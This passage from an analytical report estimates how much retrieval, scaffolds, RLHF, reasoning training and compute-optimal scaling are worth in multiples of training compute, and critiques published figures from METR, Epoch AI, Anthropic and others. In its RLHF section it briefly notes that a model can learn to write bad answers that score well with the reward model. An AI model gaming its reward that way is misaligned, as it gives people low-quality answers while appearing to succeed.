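| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published multiples average 4.9 but drop to 2.9 for the largest model, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes less effective with scale. Part of the drop comes from their method. They divide by the compute they actually spent, but the largest model scored 76.3 per cent, below the 77.7 that the curve predicts. A model that is slightly weak for its compute will probably also score lower with retrieval, which reduces the multiple even if retrieval helps just as much.

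Reading both scores from the curve avoids this problem, and Fang and colleagues do so for another model later in the paper. With this method, the gain falls from about 8 to about 4 and stays there. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest used far less compute than today's leading models.

About 14 per cent of MMLU appears somewhere in common training datasets, but removing passages that overlapped with the test questions made little difference. This suggests that the gain did not come mainly from models looking up the questions. The average gain was 2.5 in the humanities, 3.5 in the social sciences, 6.2 in science and mathematics, and 9.3 in MMLU's remaining subjects.

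Retrieval raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 1.5 to 65.7 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A model without retrieval would probably have to be vastly larger to store that many facts, so any training-compute multiple calculated from this result would be huge and not very informative.

### Answer selection and search

The verifiers described earlier, with gains of more than 26 and about 8 on mathematics, choose among answers the model has already written. Majority voting does this without a verifier. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU from 71.6 to 75.3 per cent, which Fang and colleagues convert into a gain of 2.1. This figure is approximate because the curve they used describes their own models, not the Llama family, but it is more believable than the very large multiples for majority voting on MATH because MMLU scores were rising steadily with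 compute.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that chooses among partial solutions as well as finished ones. The model proposes several next steps, tests them (for example by running the code it has written) and generates an explanation of what went wrong. A search program uses the results to decide which attempt to develop further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS uses up to 80 model calls per problem, from eight rounds of five attempts with two calls per attempt.

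GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt on HumanEval. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so they count LATS as equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so this lower bound depends on a guess.

The estimated 400-fold gain on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, depends much more heavily on the same guess, that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. LATS scored 71, and ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 32. With plain prompts, GPT-4 had scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, LATS's 39-point lead over ReAct corresponds to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. If GPT-4 took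 only five times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the gain would be 66, and if it took twenty times as much, 2,400. The calculation also assumes that ReAct's score rises with compute at the same rate as scores from plain prompts. The rate may be quite different, so the estimate of 400 is best ignored.

### Comparing one scaffold with another

A plain model can at least attempt HumanEval, which is unusual among the tasks people give to scaffolds. For most of the others, the baseline has to be a simpler scaffold. An estimate then requires measuring both how much the score rises with training compute when the simple scaffold stays the same and how much a better scaffold raises the score.

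METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, used a similar design (METR, 2024). It ran versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and questions that required browsing the web. In a basic scaffold, the pre-trained version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent of the tasks, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30 per cent. METR then added more tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

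METR describes the effect of OpenAI's post-training, about 26 points, as comparable to moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the improved scaffold. If this move again represents ten times the compute, the post-training has a gain of about 10 and the better scaffold has a gain of 10^(8/26), or about 2. But METR's scores are uncertain enough that the scaffold's true gain could be 1, which would mean no improvement. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in more than compute. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a badly matched scaffold can have a gain below 1.

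More elaborate scaffolds don't seem to have changed this picture much. METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, by measuring each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes in half of its attempts. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop in 50.7 per cent of samples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own scaffold in only 14.5 per cent of samples.

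Neither difference was significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Both products are designed for a user to check on the work from time to time, so a fully automatic test may understate how well they perform. The results also don't show that scaffolds are useless, since every model in the comparison had one.

A far larger difference appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses:

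- **The Standard harness** is the same for all developers' models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep.
- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

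The reason is clearer in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning, as OpenAI had done in training, and summarising long histories instead of cutting them raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point to the same conclusion.

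In both cases, the second harness mostly restored something the model had learned to rely on, rather than adding a new ability. Either kind of change can show up as a gap between two scaffolds.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not enough to calculate a compute multiple. That would require knowing how scores in the Standard harness rise with training compute, and OpenAI does not disclose the compute for either model. Even with this information, a perfect score could give only a lower bound.

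Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't solve the problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison, 99.9 against 7.8 per cent, is between Astra in one harness and Sol in the other. In the same harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, and that difference reflects every change OpenAI made between the two models, not only extra compute.

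### Whether training has absorbed the old gains

The early gains from prompting were large partly because the plain models could do so little without it. The pre-trained GPT-4 could use the basic scaffold only after METR gave it an example of an agent at work, and it still completed only 5 per cent of the tasks. The released versions needed no example because post-training had taught them much of what a few-shot prompt supplies.

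Something similar happened to chain of thought. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) discusses the step-by-step prompt alongside the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose developers rewarded it for writing its reasoning in a marked block before the answer. Such a model already thinks step by step, so the gain from prompting it to do so should be close to 1, even if the reasoning remains valuable. In the Standard harness, for instance, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, although it scored only 17.5 per cent at low effort.

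Direct tests of chain-of-thought prompts on recent models are not very conclusive. An informal replication, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, found that versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93 to 96 per cent on GSM8K and a common-sense test whether or not the prompt included worked reasoning. Scores this close to the maximum could easily hide a real benefit.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that telling six models to act as experts didn't consistently improve their answers to graduate-level questions. Expert prompting is a different technique from chain of thought, and its failure to help doesn't show that training absorbed it. Neither test measured its effect in compute. The shift of chain of thought from prompts into training is well documented, but nobody has measured how much of the old gain of 9 on GSM8K moved with it.

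In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ran a controlled experiment with a scaffold that made 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and combined the answers. The scaffold solved 43.6 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold's work, so that it would go through the whole procedure in a single response. The fine-tuned model's accuracy levelled off near 36 per cent.

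A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap after the same training. If the two models had learned from equal amounts of text, the larger one used about 2.4 times as much compute. The part of the scaffold's gain that training did not reproduce would then be equivalent to at most about a 2.4-fold increase in training compute on this test.

Gai and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose the task is to determine whether a route connects two points in a network. In a scaffold, the model only has to check whether one point links directly to another, while the program records visited points and selects the next one. A model of fixed depth can do only limited computation in one pass. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such model can perform the whole search by itself for every network, even with a short chain of thought.

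A longer chain of thought gives a model more steps to work with. In an experiment on modular arithmetic, a model trained to write longer chains matched and then overtook a model that used shorter chains and a search program. Training models to reason at length may therefore reproduce more of a scaffold's gain than ordinary fine-tuning can.

Stronger models may also write their own scaffolds, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) hypothesizes. ARC Prize saw that when Astra could run code, it wrote its own planners, search algorithms and models of each game. If stronger models do this, a developer who supplies such scaffolds in advance would add less than before.

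A model is less able to absorb a tool's benefit when the tool supplies information that the model lacks. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions about images with visual tools. Early in training, the tools raised its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. This gain later shrank to 3.6 points while the overall score was still rising, probably because the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself. But it could not learn to see details it had lost when converting the image into its internal form.

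Retrieval has the same advantage for documents that a model has never read. But Fang and colleagues' models had already trained on much of the text they searched, and retrieval still improved them about as much as using four times the training compute would have.

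## Estimates for fine-tuning and reasoning training

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, post-training usually changes a model's parameters, and it now provides much of what a good prompt once did. Published estimates of its benefit range from no gain to the equivalent of multiplying training compute by several thousand, depending mostly on what the test measures and how well models do on it without post-training.

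### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The model predicts the answer token by token, and training adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. Somebody has to write the answers, and the training examples don't include bad ones for comparison.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers that the model itself writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgements:

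1. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people rank them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number, r, that predicts the rankings.
3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The reward model turns the scores of two responses, A and B, into a prediction:

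probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent if A scores two points more. Developers also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its fine-tuned starting point, because otherwise it can learn to write bad answers that score well.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, the program runs the model's code. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in its successful attempts, including the steps before the answer, so nobody has to write or grade those steps. Reasoning training applies this method to models that work through a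 problem at length before they answer.

### InstructGPT and the gain of 3,900

OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these answers, it had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. It then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

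Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so this last result implies a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than about 130.

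Davidson and colleagues report a much higher figure, over 3,900, because they estimate the gain in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning improved a well-prompted GPT-3 more than making the model 30 times larger did. RLHF then improved the fine-tuned model more than making it 130 times larger did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. In a footnote to this estimate, they instead multiply 4 by 130 to get 520, but they don't explain the 4.

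The 3,900 figure is an extrapolation, not a bound in the sense used earlier. The models range from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, so a comparison between two of them can support a multiple of at most about 135. Reaching 3,900 requires assuming that each stage would help as much at sizes nobody tested. A good few-shot prompt also improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did, and including it by the same method would bring the total to over 500,000.

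Such numbers are a sign that the baseline barely improves with scale. GPT-3 learned to continue text, and a larger version does so more fluently but is not much more likely to treat the text as a request. Ouyang and colleagues chose to illustrate this with a prompt that asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3 responded with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

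Human preference was also what RLHF optimised. The reward model learned to predict which answers contractors would prefer, and training pushed InstructGPT towards answers with high predicted preference. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result doesn't merely reflect the tastes of those who had. But GPT-3 wasn't trained to please readers, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call the preference measure overly optimistic.

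### What InstructGPT gained on ordinary benchmarks

Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on most language benchmarks. The three exceptions were TruthfulQA and two tests of summarising news articles and online posts, each with a gain equivalent to using more than 130 times the training compute.

The TruthfulQA figure is doubtful. When people rated the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than plain GPT-3 of the same size, so its gain is at most 1. If it still outscores a plain model 130 times larger, plain models must get worse on this test as they grow, and the bound fails because it assumes they don't. Davidson and colleagues may have scored the test differently, but a gain that depends this much on the scoring is weak evidence about the technique.

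Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the model's scores on two reading comprehension tests, a common-sense test and French-to-English translation. They reduced these declines by mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower on the other three, so its gain on those is below 1.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both versions did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consist largely of questions with short, easily graded answers, while more than half of the customers' prompts were requests for open-ended writing or ideas.

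InstructGPT also cost more than the survey's estimate suggests. Davidson and colleagues put the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together at about 0.3 per cent of GPT-3's pre-training compute. Ouyang and colleagues report the actual amounts in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| Training | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |
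| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The two sources' estimates agree for supervised fine-tuning but differ about tenfold for reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues counted the text the model produced during reinforcement learning as if it were ordinary training text. This leaves out the compute needed to generate that text, evaluate it with other models, and train on the pre-training text mixed in. The total of about 1.8 per cent is still low, but the same shortcut would lead to larger errors for later models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning.

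### Puzzles that a model sets itself

The model can also write the answers for supervised fine-tuning, provided that something removes the wrong ones. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, did this with programming puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns "true" only for a correct answer. One simple puzzle returns "true" if adding 50,000 to the answer gives 174,653, and the program 174653 − 50000 solves it.

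Haluptzok and colleagues started from 155 puzzles written by people and three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3. Given some of the puzzles, each model generated new ones in the same style. It then made 128 attempts to solve every new puzzle, and a Python interpreter ran the attempts to check which were correct. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and fine-tuned the model on them. They did this twice, with 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in the first round and a million in the second.

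The fine-tuned models then attempted 228 other puzzles, also written by people. The table shows how many the largest model (2.7 billion parameters) solved within 100 attempts.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5% |
| Checked solutions to puzzles written by people | 74,000 | 10.5% |
| Checked puzzles from the smallest GPT-Neo | 74 million | 15.4% |
| Checked puzzles from the model itself | 66 million | 20.6% |
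| Unchecked puzzles from Codex | 113 million | 21.5% |
| Checked puzzles from Codex | 98 million | 38.2% |

Davidson and colleagues base their estimate of the gain on the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning this model improved performance more than switching to the largest one, which has 2.7 billion. All three sizes learned from the same pre-training text, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 2.7 billion divided by 125 million, or about 22. They estimate that fine-tuning used about 0.04 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

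But the baseline is a model with no fine-tuning for code. Fine-tuning on puzzles teaches the model the test's format as well as how to program, and Haluptzok and colleagues generated their puzzles to resemble the test puzzles. The rows for Codex, a larger OpenAI model trained on code, show how much a stronger baseline would matter. Fine-tuning on unchecked solutions from Codex adds 14 points and on checked ones 31, so nearly half of the improvement doesn't depend on checking solutions with the interpreter.

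The 0.04 per cent also leaves out the compute used to produce the data. With at most eight solutions kept per puzzle, a million pairs require at least 125,000 solved puzzles, and so at least 16 million attempts. Repeating the procedure with 40 times as many pairs brought only a small further improvement. Haluptzok and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned only on puzzles would get worse at understanding ordinary language, which would make its gain on other tasks less than 1.

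### The estimate for reasoning models

Haluptzok and colleagues used the interpreter to filter training examples. In reasoning training, the result of the check is the reward, and the model learns from its attempts over many more rounds. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model trained this way, appeared in 2024 and did far better on science and mathematics tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor.

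In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to express each reasoning model's improvement over the model they assumed it was built from as a multiple of training compute.

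For o1 and GPT-4o, this gives a gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with other versions of o1 and with its successor, o3, and on two mathematics tests: the hardest problems in MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition. They again found gains on the order of 10. For a second pair of models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

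This number is better founded than 3,900, because GPT models without reasoning training do improve on these tests as compute grows. It is still uncertain by a large factor, in part because the pairing of models is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, in which case the estimate for o3 includes whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the upgrade may have involved more than reasoning training. Some test questions may also have been in the training data.

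Another fault lowers the estimate. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve was fitted as if compute produced all of the improvement. Suppose scores rose by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but half of that rise came from better methods. Compute alone would then add only 10 points per tenfold increase, and a reasoning model with a 20-point lead would have a gain of 100 instead of 10. Ho and Berg mention this risk of underestimating the gain but don't correct for it.

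The curve also extends to models that nobody can build at present. Ho and Berg point out that, for very large gains, there isn't enough text to train the plain model that the multiple refers to.

### Better training or longer answers

A reasoning model does better partly because it writes much more before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly separates the effect of this extra writing from other improvements. The first gain comes from moving from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking, and the second comes from turning extended thinking on. Ho and Berg found that the two contribute about equally. Because gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would split into two equal gains of about 3.2.

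Some of the gain that this split attributes to training may come from longer answers, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. In total, the model writes about 20 to 60 times as much as its predecessor, for a gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute. A larger thinking budget also tends to produce a larger gain, so any figure for a reasoning model should be reported with that budget.

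A cleaner way to measure the effect of reasoning training would be to train a single pre-trained model with and without the reasoning stage, give both versions the same number of tokens per answer, and test them on questions written after the training ended. Comparisons of commercial models don't control for any of these factors.

### Where reasoning training helps

The gain from reasoning training varies between benchmarks, though less than the gain from most earlier enhancements. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. They saw essentially no improvement on about a tenth of these benchmarks, and on most of the others the reasoning models scored more than 5 points higher.

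The benchmarks with little or no improvement include GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. This may be because a program can check a mathematical answer but not a story, or because companies have worked harder on mathematics, but both explanations have exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests whether models can give original answers to open-ended questions, o1 and other reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

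The finding that reasoning training makes no difference on only one benchmark in ten probably overstates how widely it helps. Benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, because these are the easiest to grade, and reasoning training can use the same kind of question as practice. It might well make no difference on a larger share of everyday office tasks.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and argues that RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. This is right for a task that no plain model could do at any scale, because the multiple is undefined, but it is less convincing for GPQA Diamond, where plain models improve steadily enough that a curve can give a rough estimate of the compute they would need to match the reasoning model.

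### Why the gain probably changes with scale

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that a little training can improve a model a lot because post-training mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pre-training and seldom adds new ones. In one example, a new round of post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged.

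Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Developers had fine-tuned models on as many as 14 million worked examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then produced much higher scores. This would be very surprising if those few thousand problems had to teach mathematics from nothing. However, the comparison is of data, not compute, and a few thousand problems can require a lot of compute because the model attempts each one many times and at length during reinforcement learning.

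If post-training draws on abilities a model already has, stronger models should benefit more from it. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been of little use on models as small as GPT-2 and became important only at the scale of GPT-4. The CEG would then vary with training compute. The gain of 10 was measured near GPT-4o's training compute, and the gain could be close to 1 for a much smaller model.

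The estimated multiple also depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning methods changed the slope of the training curves. Two methods could therefore look equally good in a short trial even if one would be far ahead after a full run.

### Anthropic's threefold gain per year

The estimates so far each describe one innovation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets out when the company's models require stronger safeguards, contains an estimate for post-training enhancements as a whole. A footnote multiplies three yearly factors for the period from about 2018 to 2024:

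4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training enhancements) ≈ 35

Anthropic gives references for the 4.2 and the 2.8 but labels the 3 an "informal estimate" without further explanation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the same footnote from an earlier version of the policy. Epoch AI lists the 3 among the few estimates of progress in post-training but doubts that Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously.

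The post-training estimate nevertheless affects one of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic would require stronger security if AI sped up AI development enough to compress two years of average progress into one. At 35 times a year, two years of progress multiplies effective compute by 35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000. If post-training had contributed a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the threshold would be about 550, and with a factor of 5, about 3,500.

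Anthropic does not rely on this estimate elsewhere in the policy. It calls for a new round of comprehensive testing when a model's effective compute has risen fourfold on tests in risky fields, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up. Anthropic says it counts those improvements in months because it does not yet have a metric to estimate their impact more precisely. If the informal estimate of a threefold gain per year is right, six months of improvements would multiply effective compute by only 1.7, so the six-month rule is considerably stricter than the fourfold one.

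The estimate of 3 is a yearly rate for a period that ended before or around the release of o1, while Ho and Berg's 10 is for a single step, so the two are compatible. At a threefold gain per year, a tenfold step would equal about two years of ordinary progress in post-training.

### Whether reasoning training is still cheap

Until recently, developers of most language models spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In its illustration, a model receives $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model could perform equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training's share would rise from 1 to 9 per cent.

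Because reasoning training had become so productive, developers put more compute into it. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that this compute can grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would reach 10 per cent after four months and equal pre-training after eight. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much longer than another year. It also thinks this shift explains why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, by doing much more post-training on a smaller model.

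In its later review of progress in AI software, Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate reliably how far the share has grown since then. For the early models, Ho and Berg assume that reasoning training added less than 20 per cent to the compute of the starting model. That upper limit is twice the one in the 2023 survey, where every enhancement was below 10 per cent.

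The extra compute can be included in the gain. If reasoning training uses a share s of the pre-training compute, a fair comparison gives the plain model that compute too:

net gain = gain / (1 + s)

If reasoning training uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a gain of 10 becomes a net gain of 9.9. At 20 per cent the net gain is 8.3, and if the two used equal compute it would be 5. A developer who used that much compute on reasoning training would presumably also get a better model, so the gain before the correction would be higher than 10, but nobody has published a curve from which to calculate it. If reasoning training already used as much compute as pre-training, tripling it would double the compute for the whole run, and developers would have to weigh it against a larger model or more pre-training data.

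## Estimates for better data and a better split between data and model size

Before post-training, a developer must decide how large a model to train and what text to train it on. Once someone has worked out the right ratio of text to model size, using it costs nothing. Estimates of the gain from using that ratio range from nothing for small training runs to a factor of 18 for very large ones. For better data, most estimates lie between a factor of 2 and a factor of 12, and researchers disagree about whether data explains most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

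### Two rules for splitting compute

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of a model has to halve the amount of training text. A model that is too small can't capture everything in its text, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to make use of its size.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, the best number of parameters (N) grows with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens (D) grows as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

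Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for several lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each.
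- They fitted a formula for loss to all the results.

The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had trained an earlier model, Gopher, with about the same compute but 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against 60.0 for Gopher, and did worse on only 4 of the test's 57 subjects. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the split, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and made small changes to how it divided text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times larger, is more likely to include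 some of the text used to test it.

### Why the rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much. In later experiments, the schedule explained little of the difference.

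In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated the 2020 set-up and then corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for model size after each correction, on the RefinedWeb dataset of web text.

| Change to the set-up | Exponent for model size |
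|---|---|
| 2020 set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.50 |

The starting figure of 0.84 is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Their published rule uses the adjusted figure, 0.73.

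The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count of compute. This makes little difference for a large model, but the layer accounted for about 90 per cent of the compute in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. Small models had to train on more text than they needed just to finish warm-up. This made them seem to need a lot of text, so the amount required appeared to grow very slowly with compute.

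Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Pearce and Song took the formula from the Chinchilla experiments, excluded the embedding parameters, simulated models of the sizes used in 2020 and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

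The two papers weigh the causes of the error differently, but both trace it to measurements on small models. Kaplan and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and developers then used their rule to design models a hundred times that size.

### Calculating the gain from a better split

Gundlach and colleagues convert the change of rule into a multiple of compute without training any models. They assume that the loss formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is exactly right:

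L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. If a developer always chooses the best split, the formula reduces to a relation between loss and compute, which can be turned around to give the compute needed for any loss:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

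The gain at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, then takes four steps:

1. Find the model that the 2020 rule recommends. Its size is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, or about 50 billion parameters, and its training text is 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27, or about 43 billion tokens.
2. Put these numbers into the loss formula. The loss is 1.69 + 0.093 + 0.433, or about 2.22.
3. Find the compute at which the best split reaches the same loss. This is 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / 0.526^6.5, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.
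4. Divide 1.3 × 10²² by 3.5 × 10²¹ to get a gain of about 3.7.

Most of the avoidable loss in step 2 comes from the last term. The model has less than one token of text per parameter, so making it larger would hardly reduce the loss.

Gundlach and colleagues combine the steps into one equation:

gain = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

They also offer a simpler power law for large budgets, but at 10²³ FLOP it gives 3.0 while the full equation gives 7.3, so the full equation is safer. The next table shows its results at several budgets. The last column uses constants from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, as quoted by Pearce and Song.

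| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion | 6 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
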